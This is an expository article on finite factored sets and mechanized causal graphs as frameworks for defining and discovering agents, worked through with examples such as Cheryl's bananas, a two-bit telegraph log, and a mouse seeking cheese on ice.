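# Factored sets and mechanized causal graphs as ways to define and discover agents

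## What defining and discovering an agent requires

Finite factored sets and mechanized causal graphs are mathematical frameworks for describing what depends on what in a system. AI safety researchers introduced them in 2021 and 2022. Both are relevant to what makes something an agent, meaning a system that acts for the sake of its actions' consequences, and to how an observer might find one without knowing in advance where to look.

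*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes agents from other systems by what would happen if the world worked differently. A rock can be exactly the right size to block a pipe, and a firm can set the price at which its profit is highest. Both the rock's size and the firm's price suit an outcome, so the two cases look alike as long as nothing changes, though most people would say that only the firm has a purpose. The firm would probably choose another price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price, whereas the rock would stay the same if the pipe were wider, and the water would run past it.

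Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed in 2018 that a system is an agent if naming a goal that its behaviour serves makes that behaviour shorter to describe. Kenton and colleagues object that this considers only what the system actually does, so a rock that happens to serve a goal perfectly may count as an agent. The definition also fails for very simple choices, because the description of a single yes or no is already as short as it can be. Alex Flint's 2020 proposal identifies "optimizing systems", parts of the universe that move predictably towards a small set of target states, but does not specify which part of such a system is the agent and which is its surroundings. Kenton and colleagues instead call a system an agent when it would change its policy, the set of rules by which it acts, if its actions had different effects. Applying that definition requires a description of what influences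 what and a clear meaning for "if its actions had different effects", and causal models supply both.

### Causal graphs and interventions

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates most of the basic notions. Cheryl sometimes has a potassium deficiency, which makes her likely to eat a banana on her way to work and likely to get a migraine. Eating the banana doesn't affect the migraine. Three *variables* describe her morning, each 1 for yes and 0 for no: *K* for the deficiency, *B* for the banana, and *M* for the migraine. A *causal graph* is a diagram without cycles in which an arrow from one variable to another stands for direct causal influence. Cheryl's has two arrows, *K* → *B* and *K* → *M*. Whether an influence is direct depends on which variables the diagram includes. If Cheryl's also had a variable for a craving, the arrow from *K*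 to *B* might be replaced by one from *K* to the craving and another from the craving to *B*.

*Structural equations* add detail to the arrows by specifying how each variable's value depends on its direct causes and an error term, which stands for everything the model omits. For example, the equation for the banana can be *B* = *K* if *U* = 0 and *B* = 1 − *K* if *U* = 1, where *U* is an error term that equals 1 with probability 0.1. The migraine has an equation of the same form with its own error term. If Cheryl is deficient on a fifth of all days, these equations determine every probability in the example. She eats a banana with probability 0.9 on deficient days and 0.1 on other days, and the same probabilities hold for migraines.

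Two variables are *independent* if learning the value of one doesn't change the probabilities of the other. Bananas and migraines are not independent. The chance of a migraine is about 0.65 on days with a banana and about 0.12 on days without, because a banana is a sign of the deficiency. But they are *conditionally independent* given *K*. On a day known to be deficient, the chance of a migraine is 0.9 with or without a banana.

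A rule called *d-separation* lets one read such facts off the graph. It applies to a set of variables whose values one knows and to the paths between two other variables, which may follow arrows in either direction. A variable where two arrows on a path meet head to head is called a collider, and it blocks the path unless the set contains it or something it affects. Any other variable along the way blocks the path if it is in the set. The set d-separates the two variables if every path between them is blocked. In Cheryl's graph the only path is *B* ← *K* → *M*, and knowing *K* blocks it. *Causal Inference Sequence Part II* retells an example of a collider from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A lawn sprinkler comes on at random, whatever the weather, so whether it is on gives no information about rain. But someone who sees wet grass and a sprinkler that is off can conclude that it has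 probably rained.

Two conditions tie graphs to probabilities. Under the *Markov condition*, variables that the graph d-separates are probabilistically independent. Pearl and Thomas Verma proved that this holds whenever the error terms are independent. The *faithfulness condition* is the converse, that the only independences are those that d-separation implies. It can fail by coincidence. If bananas relieved migraines by exactly enough to cancel the harm done by the deficiency, *K* and *M* would be independent even though *K* affects *M* along two routes. In linear models, the parameters that produce such exact cancellation form a set of measure zero, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats faithfulness as a methodological rule rather than a law.

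Faithfulness can also fail without any coincidence, when one variable exactly determines another. Suppose a laboratory report always matches *K* exactly. Once either is known, the other carries no further information about the banana, so a faithful graph would have no arrow between the banana and either of them. But both are correlated with the banana, so no graph over these three variables is faithful.

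Where the conditions hold, one can infer causes from probabilities, though often only partially. The independences in Cheryl's data fit *B* ← *K* → *M*, *B* → *K* → *M* and *M* → *K* → *B* equally well. Among graphs that link three variables in a row, only the collider, in which both arrows point to the middle variable, can be identified from its independences alone.

Experiments can settle more. To *intervene* on a variable is to set it from outside, overriding its usual causes, and let the rest of the system respond. In the equations, *B* = 1 replaces the old equation for *B*; in the graph, the arrow into *B* disappears. If someone hands Cheryl a banana, or takes hers away, her chance of a migraine is 0.26 either way. Suppose she gains one unit of value from a banana and loses twenty from a migraine. With the observed probabilities, the expected value is about −12 if she eats the banana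 and about −2.4 if she doesn't. With the interventional probabilities, it is −4.2 if she eats and −5.2 if she doesn't, so she should eat the banana. One can also intervene on a rule instead of a value, for instance by changing how strongly the deficiency causes migraines. The experiment with the firm intervenes on a rule, since it changes how customers respond to prices and lets the firm choose its own prices.

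### Agents inside the world they act on

When Cheryl treats her breakfast as an intervention, she reasons as if she were changing her own graph from outside it. This is often harmless. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to describe when it isn't. One of them, Alexei, plays a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so to him it is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold every possible version of the game in his head, and he never has to think about himself. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner, is this kind of agent. It weighs all computable environments and picks the actions with the highest expected reward, but no computer could run it, so it cannot be part of any environment it considers.

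Emmy, by contrast, lives in the world she is trying to improve. She is an *embedded agent*, a part of the world that other parts can predict, model and change. Demski and Garrabrant list four consequences. She has no well-defined input and output channels; she is smaller than her environment, so she cannot store a full model of it; she can reason about and alter herself; and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything else.

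For such an agent, one cannot assume a fixed boundary between agent and environment. Suppose two robots run the same program and have had the same experiences, so that whatever the first decides, the second will decide too. Whether the first should reason as though it controlled one body or two depends on where one draws the boundary of the agent, which physics does not determine. One also cannot assume that the agent's parts share its aims, because a system that searches hard for good solutions may create parts that run their own searches with different aims.

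It is hard to define "if I acted differently" for an agent that knows its own source code. In the five-and-ten problem, which Demski and Garrabrant take from earlier work, such a program can take five dollars or ten and values only the money. If it is certain that it will not take the ten, the probability of any result given that it does is zero divided by zero, so standard conditional probability fails. Using logical implication instead can lead the program to take the smaller amount. Suppose it searches for a proof that taking five leads to more money than taking ten, takes the five if it finds one, and otherwise takes the ten. If the sentence "if I take five I get five, and if I take ten I get nothing" has a proof, the program finds it and takes the five. The sentence is then true, because the first half holds and the second half has a false condition, which implies anything. The program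 can therefore prove that if the sentence is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, any sentence for which this can be proved is itself provable, so given enough time the program finds the proof and takes the five dollars.

An experimenter outside the program avoids this trap by resetting the program's output and watching what follows. The test that separates the firm from the rock relies on such an outside position, which is easy to find for a pipe but much harder to find when copies or predictions of the agent respond to the same change.

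### Where the two frameworks come from

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), came to factored sets through his work on embedded agency. In his announcement, *Saving Time* (MIRI, 2021), he describes his motive as rescuing the concept of time from the causal loops of decision theory. An agent's choice depends on the effects it expects and also shapes those effects, so the effects seem to come both before and after the choice. His technical paper, *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021), addresses a narrower problem. Pearl's methods infer causal order from statistics about a list of variables chosen in advance, and Garrabrant argues that much of the inference depends on that choice. He begins instead with a bare set of possible worlds and their probabilities, counts every way of sorting the worlds into groups as a possible variable,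 and infers an order in time from the ways of writing the set as a product of independent factors. Many of these variables determine one another's values, as the laboratory report and the deficiency do, and Pearl's methods of inference fail in such cases. Agency enters only in the closing part of the paper, which Garrabrant labels as speculative and expects to contain dead ends. In *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, he said he had thought of agency as a kind of time travel, in which the future affects the past through the agent's model of it. After building a theory in which time does not loop, he felt somewhat more confused than before about how to define an agent.

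Mechanized causal graphs grew out of the study of incentives. Researchers at DeepMind and elsewhere had been drawing *causal influence diagrams*, causal graphs that mark some variables as an agent's decisions and others as its utilities, the quantities it tries to raise. They used these diagrams to predict what a training method would encourage before anyone used it. The predictions are only as reliable as the diagram, and DeepMind's summary of the work, *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (2022), starts from the question of how to tell whether a diagram is accurate. It proposes an experiment in which one gives each variable a companion variable that represents the rule governing it, changes the rules one at a time, and observes which other rules change in response. The links between these companion variables reveal which variables are decisions. Philip Dawid had used similar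 companion variables in 2002 but had not explored links between them. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under five stated assumptions, their procedure correctly identifies agents, their decisions and their utilities. They consider their definition close to Garrabrant's time travel, because the links run from the rules for later variables back to the rule for the decision.

Garrabrant's factored sets framework assumes no list of variables and needs no experiments. Kenton and colleagues' mechanized causal graphs require a list of variables and a reliable way to measure and set everything on it, including the rules. Kenton and colleagues developed their framework to identify agents, while this remains a suggested use of Garrabrant's.

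### Three tests

A framework should be able to describe embedded agents, which other parts of the world predict, copy or rewrite. It should do this without requiring the modeller to draw a boundary beforehand and without making an event its own cause.

*Coarse-grained variables.* People reason about temperatures and prices, which summarize many finer facts, and causal graphs can go wrong when the summary is crude. Suppose Cheryl's migraines (*M*) and banana-eating (*B*) both depend on how low her potassium is, but *K* records only "low" or "normal". Eating a banana on a "low" day is then evidence that the level is very low, so *B* and *M* are no longer independent given *K*. Variables that overlap cause similar trouble. If *X*, *Y* and *Z* are unrelated quantities, the sums *X* + *Y* and *Y* + *Z* are still correlated, though neither affects the other. Kenton and colleagues advise modellers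 to choose variables that do not constrain one another logically, and acknowledge that whether their method finds an agent may depend on the level of detail. A framework should be able to handle a variable together with its own summary, and should identify the same agents when the level of detail changes.

*Detection in trained systems.* The designers of a neural network choose its training but do not write its decision rules, so finding out whether it pursues a goal requires measurement. Kenton and colleagues have a theoretical procedure for this, which they expect to be most practical where experiments are easy to run, as in software simulations. Garrabrant told Filan that he hoped his work would help less directly. A network's individual neurons may be poor variables because each mixes several quantities that would describe the computation more simply, and a theory that infers variables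 from data might help find better ones. He did not expect anyone to apply his mathematics to networks directly.

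## Two bits of unknown order: how a factored set infers time

Suppose a telegraph line carries one bit at a time, and a log records each bit sent and the bit received. The log's two columns have no headings, so a reader who sees the pair 01 can't tell which column came first. Garrabrant's first example of inferring time is a more abstract version of this problem, with four possible worlds, the strings 00, 01, 10 and 11, and no account of where they come from. The telegraph and the probabilities below are added to make the example concrete.

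Let *X* be the first bit and *Y* the second. *X* is 0 with probability 0.3. The line delivers a bit unchanged with probability 0.8 and otherwise flips it, whether the bit is 0 or 1. Let *V* be whether the two bits are equal. *V* is independent of *X*, so the probability of each world is the probability of its *X* value times the probability of its *V* value.

| World | *X* | *Y* | *V* | Probability |
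|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | equal | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 |
| 01 | 0 | 1 | unequal | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | unequal | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | equal | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 |

Someone with a long log can estimate the four probabilities but doesn't know the process behind them. The two bits are dependent. *Y* is 0 in 38% of entries, so if the bits were independent, 00 would have probability 0.3 × 0.38 = 0.114 instead of 0.24. A causal graph over *X* and *Y* therefore needs an arrow, but the arrow can point either way. With *X* → *Y*, *Y* is 0 with probability 0.8 if *X* is 0 and 0.2 if *X* is 1. With *Y* → *X*, *Y* is 0 with probability 0.38, and *X* is 0 with probability 0.63 if *Y* is 0 and 0.10 if *Y* is 1. Both graphs reproduce the table exactly, and so would a hidden common cause.

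The table is asymmetric, though. The bits are equal 80% of the time whether *X* is 0 or 1, but 63% of the time when *Y* is 0 and 90% when *Y* is 1. So *V* is independent of *X* but not of *Y*. Under Garrabrant's method, this implies that *X* comes before *Y*.

### Ways of factoring four worlds

A *partition* of a set of worlds divides it into non-empty groups that don't overlap and together cover the set. The variable *X* is the partition into {00, 01} and {10, 11}, *Y* is the partition into {00, 10} and {01, 11}, and *V* is the partition into {00, 11} and {01, 10}. Four worlds have 15 partitions, and each counts as a variable. *V* is therefore as much a variable as *X* and *Y*, although the log has no column for it.

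A *factorization* is a set of partitions, called *factors*, such that choosing one group from each factor always leaves exactly one world. Garrabrant excludes partitions with a single group, which carry no information. *X* and *V* form a factorization, since "the first bit is 1" and "the bits are unequal" leave only the world 10, and the other three combinations also leave one each. Rohin Shah (2021), in the *Alignment Newsletter*, treats factors as questions, using the example of a menu with chai, Caesar salad, lasagna, lava cake, Sprite and strawberry sorbet. Asking whether an item is a drink, a dessert or savory, and whether it is hot or cold, always identifies it. Asking for its first letter and its temperature doesn't, because lasagna and lava cake are both hot and begin with L.

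The numbers of groups in the factors must multiply to the number of worlds. For four worlds, this allows one factor with four groups or two factors with two groups each. In the second case both factors must split the worlds evenly, and *X*, *Y* and *V* are the only even splits. There are therefore four factorizations:

- the single partition that puts every world in a group of its own;
- *X* and *Y*;
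- *X* and *V*;
- *Y* and *V*.

A *finite factored set* is a finite set of worlds together with one of its factorizations. A set with a prime number of worlds has only one factorization, which consists of a single factor, but for other sizes the number of factorizations grows very quickly.

### History, orthogonality and time

The *history* of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. If the factors are *X* and *V*, the history of *X* is {*X*}, but the history of *Y* is {*X*, *V*}, because working out the second bit requires knowing both the first bit and whether the two are equal.

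Each variable has exactly one smallest set of factors that suffices to work it out. To see why, suppose that two sets of factors, *C* and *D*, each suffice, and take any two worlds that agree on the factors *C* and *D* share. Build a hybrid world that copies its *C* factors from the first world and all its other factors from the second. The hybrid agrees with the first world on all of *C* and with the second on all of *D*, so the variable has the same value in all three. The shared factors are therefore enough by themselves, which means that discarding superfluous factors always leads to the same smallest set.

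Two variables are *orthogonal* if their histories have no factor in common. One variable is *before* another if its history is contained in the other's, and *strictly before* it if the other's history also has something more. The answers depend on the factorization:

| Factors | History of *X* | History of *Y* | History of *V* | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one factor, *W*, with four groups | *W* | *W* | *W* | all simultaneous |
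| *X* and *Y* | *X* | *Y* | *X*, *Y* | *X* and *Y* before *V* |
| *X* and *V* | *X* | *X*, *V* | *V* | *X* and *V* before *Y* |
| *Y* and *V* | *Y*, *V* | *Y* | *V* | *Y* and *V* before *X* |

Shah compares histories to the light cones of physics. If one event causes another, everything that could have influenced the cause could also have influenced the effect. In *Factored space models*, Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) call this order *structural time* because if someone learned the values of the factors one at a time, in any order, they would know the value of the earlier variable no later than that of the later one. The order can also be defined without mentioning factors, since *X* is before *Y* exactly when every variable orthogonal to *Y* is also orthogonal to *X*.

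In this notion of time, "before" means roughly "dependent on fewer of the basic facts". Unlike everyday time, it has no durations and doesn't require a process that leads from the earlier variable to the later one. If the factors are three dice, the total of two of them is strictly before the total of all three, even if a player reads both totals at the same moment.

### Conditional orthogonality

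Conditioning on an event can connect factors that were separate. If *X* and *V* are again the factors, learning that *Y* is 0 leaves only the worlds 00 and 10. In 00 the first bit is 0 and the bits are equal, while in 10 the first bit is 1 and the bits are unequal. In these two worlds, neither *X* nor *V* can change without the other.

The definition of a conditional history accounts for this. The history of *X* given an event is the smallest set of factors that meets two conditions. First, the factors must determine *X* within the event. Second, for any two worlds in the event, combining the chosen factors from one with the remaining factors from the other must produce a world that is also in the event. Given that *Y* is 0, the factor *X* alone meets the first condition but not the second, because combining the *X* of 00 with the *V* of 10 produces 01, where *Y* is 1. The conditional history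 of *X* is therefore {*X*, *V*}, and so is that of *V*.

Two variables are *conditionally orthogonal* given a third if, for each value of the third, their conditional histories have no factor in common. *X* and *V* are orthogonal, but not given *Y*. Similarly, the sprinkler and the rain are orthogonal, but not once someone sees wet grass. An observation can link some factors without linking them all. In Shah's example, where the factors are three bits, learning that the first two are equal adds the second bit to the first bit's history but not the third, which can still change freely.

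### The fundamental theorem

The definitions so far don't mention probability. Garrabrant connects them to it with what he calls the fundamental theorem of finite factored sets. A *product distribution* assigns probabilities to the groups of each factor separately and multiplies them to get the probability of a world, as in the telegraph table. According to the theorem, *X* and *Y* are orthogonal given *Z* if and only if they are independent given *Z* in every product distribution. D-separation is related in the same way to the distributions that fit a graph, but only for the graph's own variables, whereas Garrabrant's theorem covers every partition.

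The proof turns events into polynomials. Write *a* and *b* for "the first bit is 0" and "the first bit is 1", and *e* and *u* for "equal" and "unequal". The world 00 becomes *ae*, 01 becomes *au*, 10 becomes *bu* and 11 becomes *be*. An event becomes the sum of its worlds:

- *X* = 0 is *ae* + *au* = *a*(*e* + *u*);
- "equal" is *ae* + *be* = (*a* + *b*)*e*;
- *Y* = 0 is *ae* + *bu*, which doesn't factor;
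- the set of all worlds is (*a* + *b*)(*e* + *u*).

Two events are independent if the product of their polynomials equals the polynomial for both together times the polynomial for all worlds. For *X* = 0 and "equal", both sides are *ae*(*a* + *b*)(*e* + *u*), so the events are independent for any values of the variables. For *X* = 0 and *Y* = 0, the left side minus the right is *ab*(*e* + *u*)(*u* − *e*). With the telegraph's probabilities, this difference is 0.3 × 0.7 × 1 × (0.2 − 0.8) = −0.126, which matches 0.114 − 0.24. The difference is zero only if *u* = *e*, meaning the line flips exactly half of all bits.

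The general argument has the same structure. If two variables have disjoint conditional histories, the polynomials split into parts with no letters in common, the two sides match, and the variables are independent in every product distribution. Conversely, suppose the variables are independent in every product distribution. Any positive numbers can be rescaled into probabilities, so the difference between the two sides is zero for all positive numbers. A polynomial that is zero throughout such a region is zero everywhere, so the two sides are the same polynomial. No letter appears twice in any term of an event's polynomial, so the polynomial can only split by separating some of the set's factors from the others. Garrabrant splits the conditioning event's polynomial into irreducible pieces and shows that each piece must also divide the polynomials for all the values of one of the two variables.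 The set's factors in that piece are then irrelevant to that variable, so no factor can matter to both.

### Hidden factors and the proof that X comes first

The log doesn't show which factorization is right, and the right one might involve things the log doesn't record. Garrabrant therefore works with models of the four strings instead of factoring the strings themselves. A *model* is a factored set of any size, together with a function that maps each of its worlds to one of the strings. Several worlds may map to the same string, so the model can contain hidden factors. Each variable defined on the strings is then also a variable in the model and has a history there.

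To infer an order, we collect rules about which variables are orthogonal and which aren't, then find what holds in every model that satisfies them. Two rules are enough for the telegraph. *X* and *V* are orthogonal, and *V* isn't orthogonal to itself, which means its value isn't fixed in advance. The factorization into *X* and *V* satisfies both rules, so at least one model exists.

In any model that obeys them, *X* can be worked out from *Y* and *V*, because the second bit and whether the two bits are equal determine the first. So every factor in the history of *X* is in the history of *Y* or of *V*. *X* and *V* are orthogonal, so their histories share no factors. The history of *X* is therefore contained in the history of *Y*, which means *X* is before *Y*. The same reasoning with *X* and *V* exchanged shows that the history of *V* is also contained in the history of *Y*. Since *V* isn't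 fixed, its history has at least one factor, and that factor isn't in the history of *X*. The history of *Y* therefore contains every factor in the history of *X* and at least one more, so *X* is strictly before *Y*.

The proof does not depend on how many factors there are. Even if the first bit depended on the moods of a dozen clerks and the flips depended on the weather along the route, the order would be the same.

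The rules do exclude some models that a graph user would find natural. Shah translates a graph in which rain causes a wet sidewalk into three factors: whether it rains, whether the sidewalk gets wet if it rains, and whether it gets wet if it doesn't. Garrabrant and Wache's paper generalizes this to any causal graph, with one factor for each variable and each combination of values of its direct causes. Among the graph's variables, structural independence is then equivalent to d-separation, and one variable is strictly before another exactly when it is a direct or indirect cause of it. For *X* → *Y*, the factors are the bit sent, what the line delivers if the bit is 0, and what it delivers if the bit is 1, which gives eight worlds behind the four strings. In this model *V* depends on all three factors, so it isn't orthogonal to *X*. The two would be independent in the log only because two unrelated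 error rates happened to be the same. The translation of *Y* → *X* fails for a similar reason.

Hidden factors matter more in Garrabrant's second example, which adds a third bit, *Z*. Suppose *Y* goes through a second line and comes out as *Z*. In the log, *Z* depends on *X* and on *V*, but on neither once *Y* is known, and *Y* doesn't fully determine *Z*. Together with the independence of *X* and *V*, these facts imply that *X* comes strictly before *Y* and *Y* strictly before *Z*. A graph over only *X*, *Y* and *Z* could run from *X* to *Z*, from *Z* to *X*, or outwards from *Y*, as with Cheryl's bananas and migraines.

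Garrabrant's model for this case has a third factor with three values: set the last bit to 0, set it to 1, or copy the second bit. That gives twelve worlds for eight visible strings. A reader of Garrabrant's post *Finite Factored Sets: Inferring Time* (2021) proposed a simpler model with one world per string, in which the third factor is whether the last two bits are equal. Both models obey the rules, but the reader's requires a second line that flips zeros and ones equally often, while Garrabrant's also allows one that flips zeros more often than ones. The rules therefore determine the order of the bits but not the mechanism that produces them.

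### Whether the independence is a coincidence

The inference assumes that *X* and *V* are independent because of the structure, but their independence could be an accident. Suppose the log's second column was the input, with 38% zeros, and the line flipped 37% of zeros and 10% of ones. The log would look exactly the same, and the method would get the order backwards.

Such an accident happens only when the mix of bits exactly matches the two error rates. If the share of zeros at the input rose from 38% to 40% and the error rates stayed the same, the bits would be equal 81% of the time when *X* is 0 and 79% of the time when *X* is 1, so whether they are equal would no longer be independent of *X*. Garrabrant and colleagues prove more generally that if two variables are independent in every product distribution within some region, however small, they are independent in all product distributions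 and hence structurally independent. An accidental independence can therefore hold only on a thin surface in the space of probabilities, and almost any change to the probabilities breaks it.

This is a version of the faithfulness condition, extended from the variables in a graph to all the variables one can compute from them. It has the same weakness: one can't tell an exact independence from a near one using a finite log. Detecting the difference between 81% and 79% would take around 4,000 entries. But the theorem also suggests checking whether the independence holds in every month. If the mix of traffic varies from month to month while the line stays the same, only a structural independence will pass.

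The extended condition also prevents the method from inferring order in many ordinary cases. If a line flips 20% of zeros and 10% of ones, neither bit in the log is independent of *V*, so neither rule about order applies. Garrabrant speculates that counting parameters could sometimes make it possible to infer time even without independences. Two binary factors have two free probabilities, whereas an arbitrary distribution over four worlds has three. Data from a model with few factors will therefore lie on a restricted surface, whose shape may give information about the factors. This would not help with two bits from the uneven line, because the line has three free probabilities and its data would not be restricted to such a surface.

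### Fair bits

The method fails if the operator sends zeros and ones equally often. With the same line, the four strings then have probabilities 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. Exchanging the columns leaves this table unchanged, so no method could recover the order from the log. *V* is now independent of both *X* and *Y*, so its history can't share a factor with either of theirs. But every factor in the history of *V* must be in the history of *X* or of *Y*, so the history of *V* must be empty. That would fix the value of *V*, which in fact varies, so no factored set obeys all three rules. Anyone who checked only *X* against *V* would conclude that *X* came first, and anyone who checked only *Y* against *V* would conclude that *Y* did.

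One fair bit is enough to cause this contradiction. If the operator sends 30% zeros but the line flips half of all bits, *X* is independent of both *Y* and *V*, and the contradiction arises for *X* instead. With two fair and independent bits, all four strings are equally likely, and each of the three variables is independent of the other two. Orthogonality relations can't match this pattern, because a variable orthogonal to each of two others is always orthogonal to the pair, and any two of these variables determine the third. One application Garrabrant had in mind was inferring an order among mathematical statements from the probabilities a reasoner gives them before they are proved. He calls the equal distribution over four worlds a major obstacle to this application, and he expects approximately equal distributions over four possibilities to be common there.

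Shah considers the fair case accidental because it depends on a very special probability. Garrabrant and colleagues make the same point with two fair coins and a variable for whether they differ. Each coin is independent of that variable, but only as long as both coins are exactly fair. If the first coin were biased to 51%, the second coin would become dependent on the variable, while the first would stay independent as long as the second is fair. They write that the first coin would become dependent, but this error doesn't affect their general point.

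It is less reassuring than it sounds, because people produce exact halves on purpose. Anyone who records exam marks in two subjects as "above the median" or "below the median" gets two fair bits. Whether a student is in the same half for both subjects is then independent of each bit taken alone, however the marks are related. *Factored space models* gives encryption as a more extreme example. Combining a message with a random key, bit by bit, produces a coded text that is independent of the message, although it was computed from it. A factored set can describe this correctly, with the message and the coded text having overlapping histories but happening to be statistically independent. The difficulty is in inferring the structure from data, because someone who sees only the messages and the coded texts would take them to be unrelated.

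### Adding V to the graph

A defender of causal graphs can reply that a graph can include *V* too. With *X*, *V* and *Y* as the variables, the only independence is between *X* and *V*, and the only graph that fits is the collider *X* → *Y* ← *V*. This gives the same order as the factored set by a more familiar method. Testing functions of the given variables also predates factored sets, since Ciarán Lee and Robert Spekkens published a method of causal discovery based on such tests in 2017, though Garrabrant and colleagues point out that it covers only two binary variables.

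So for two bits, factored sets have only the small advantage that the user doesn't have to think of *V*. There are few other candidates with two bits, but a larger set of worlds has a great many partitions. No faithful graph can include them all, so a graph user needs some way to choose among them.

Garrabrant thinks this choice can also be inferred. He adapts an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, in which a symbol is either 0 or 1 and either blue or green. One could instead describe it by its digit and by whether it is "bleen", meaning a blue 0 or a green 1. The two descriptions carry the same information, and logically neither is more basic. But if the digit and the color are independent and neither is evenly split, both come strictly before "bleen" in structural time. This gives an empirical reason to call color a more natural concept than "bleen". The order here has little to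 do with clock time, so "more primitive" describes it better than "earlier".

### Decidability and infinite sets

Garrabrant found the proofs for the two examples by hand. In 2021 he didn't know whether the general problem is *decidable*, meaning that some procedure always determines, in finitely many steps, whether a given order follows from given rules. If the order doesn't follow, checking all models from smallest to largest will eventually turn up one that violates it. If the order does follow, the search never ends, because there are always larger models to check. A limit on the size of the models that need checking would solve this, but Garrabrant didn't have one. A usable method would also have to be fast. The forum LessWrong has an index of posts on the subject, *Finite Factored Sets*, with entries up to November 2025, and none of the titles announces a proof of decidability.

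There has been more progress on infinite sets, which are needed for continuous quantities and continuous time. Garrabrant gave two examples of what can go wrong, both using an infinite series of coin tosses as the factors. The first is the question of whether the number of heads is finite. No single toss affects the answer, so any sufficient set of tosses can be made smaller, and there is no smallest one. If the history includes only the tosses that appear in every sufficient set, it is empty, even though the question has two possible answers. The second example uses the events "no heads at all" and "nothing but heads". Both depend on every toss, so they shouldn't count as orthogonal. Yet in every product distribution at least one of them has probability zero, which makes them independent, contrary to the fundamental theorem. Garrabrant conjectured that the theorem would still hold for finitely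 many factors with infinitely many values each.

*Countably Factored Spaces* (2021), a post by the pseudonymous Diffractor, extended history, orthogonality and time to a broad class of spaces with an infinite list of factors. It defines the history as the intersection of all sufficient sets, one of three options Garrabrant had suggested. In *A Theory of Structural Independence*, Mayer (2024) proved a version of the fundamental theorem for any number of factors, finite or infinite. Mayer considers only distributions that agree with a fixed reference distribution about which events have probability zero. Under that restriction, Garrabrant's examples are not a problem. With independent tosses, the number of heads is finite with probability either zero or one, so one answer to whether it is finite can be ignored, and an empty history is correct. Likewise, at least one of "no heads at all" and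 "nothing but heads" has probability zero under the reference distribution, so that event also has an empty history.

Conditioning also needs a different treatment, because the finite definition conditions on each value of a variable in turn, and a single value of a continuous variable usually has probability zero. In Mayer's theory, the conditional history is itself random, a set of factors that can vary with the value observed, and two variables are structurally independent if their histories are disjoint with probability one. Mayer gives an example in which checking each value separately, as the finite definition does, leads to the wrong result. The theory characterizes independence and doesn't yet infer time from data, though Mayer expects it to lead to better methods of causal discovery.

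## A mouse on ice: how a mechanized causal graph identifies a decision and a goal

A mouse stands in the middle of three squares in a row and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. Cheese lies on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Kenton and colleagues use this as a minimal example of an agent that their method can find.

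Three variables describe one round. *D* is the mouse's choice, *X* is the square where it ends up, and *U* is 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The causal graph is *D* → *X* → *U*. Going right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left finds it with probability 0.30, so a mouse that wants cheese goes right.

In a log of such rounds, the mouse would go right every time. A clockwork mouse that can only turn right would leave the same log, so no analysis of the frequencies could tell the two apart. If the probability that the cheese is on the right drops from 0.9 to 0.1, going right finds it with probability 0.30 and going left with probability 0.70. A live mouse that learns of this change goes left, while the clockwork mouse keeps turning right.

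### A variable for every rule

To show this difference in a graph, Kenton and colleagues add a *mechanism variable* for each of these three *object-level* variables, representing how that variable depends on its direct causes. The mechanism of *X* is how slippery the ice is, given by the probability *p* that the mouse ends up where it chose. The mechanism of *U* is where the cheese tends to be, given by the probability *q* that it is on the right. The mechanism of *D* is the mouse's decision rule, which is just "go right" or "go left" because the mouse observes nothing before it chooses.

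Choosing to go right instead of left changes the mouse's probability of finding the cheese by (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1). This change is positive when *p* and *q* are both above one half or both below it, negative when one is above and the other below, and zero when either is one half.

| *p* (ice) | *q* (cheese) | Going right finds cheese | Going left finds cheese | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
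| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | either |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | either |

In the mechanized graph, each mechanism variable has an arrow to its own object-level variable. The live mouse's graph also has arrows from the ice mechanism and the cheese mechanism to the decision rule. The clockwork mouse's graph is the same except that it lacks these two arrows.

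Formally, a *mechanized structural causal model* is a set of structural equations over these two groups of variables, in which each object-level variable has exactly one mechanism variable among its direct causes. Arrows among mechanisms can form cycles, since two players in a game may each adapt their rule to the other's, but arrows among object-level variables can't. Equations with cycles may have no solution, one or several, just as a game may have several equilibria. Kenton and colleagues assume that there is always exactly one solution.

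### Changing one round or every round

An intervention on an object-level variable sets its value and leaves all the rules unchanged. For example, someone might lift the mouse onto the left square after it has chosen to go right. By then the mouse has already settled on its decision rule and can't adapt it. An intervention on a mechanism changes a rule before the mouse settles on its own, so the mouse can adapt.

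*Agency from a Causal Perspective*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, illustrates the distinction with Mr Jones, who runs a sprinkler to keep his lawn green. He can change his watering habits if someone replaces the grass with a kind that needs less water, but not in response to a one-off change in the grass's color, because that happens after he has chosen his habits.

The agent must also be able to learn that the rules have changed. If an experimenter put the cheese on the left in most rounds but hid this from the mouse, the mouse would keep choosing right and find cheese in only 30% of rounds. Because its behavior would not change, an observer would mistake it for a mechanism that cannot adapt.

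An experimenter can measure mechanisms by putting the mouse back in the middle square again and again, with the mouse learning only from earlier rounds. To change a mechanism, the experimenter makes the same change in every round. To measure one, they wait until the mouse's behaviour has settled and then count outcomes. A hundred rounds would usually give *q* to within about six percentage points, and an exact value would take infinitely many. An object-level intervention changes a single round after the behaviour has settled.

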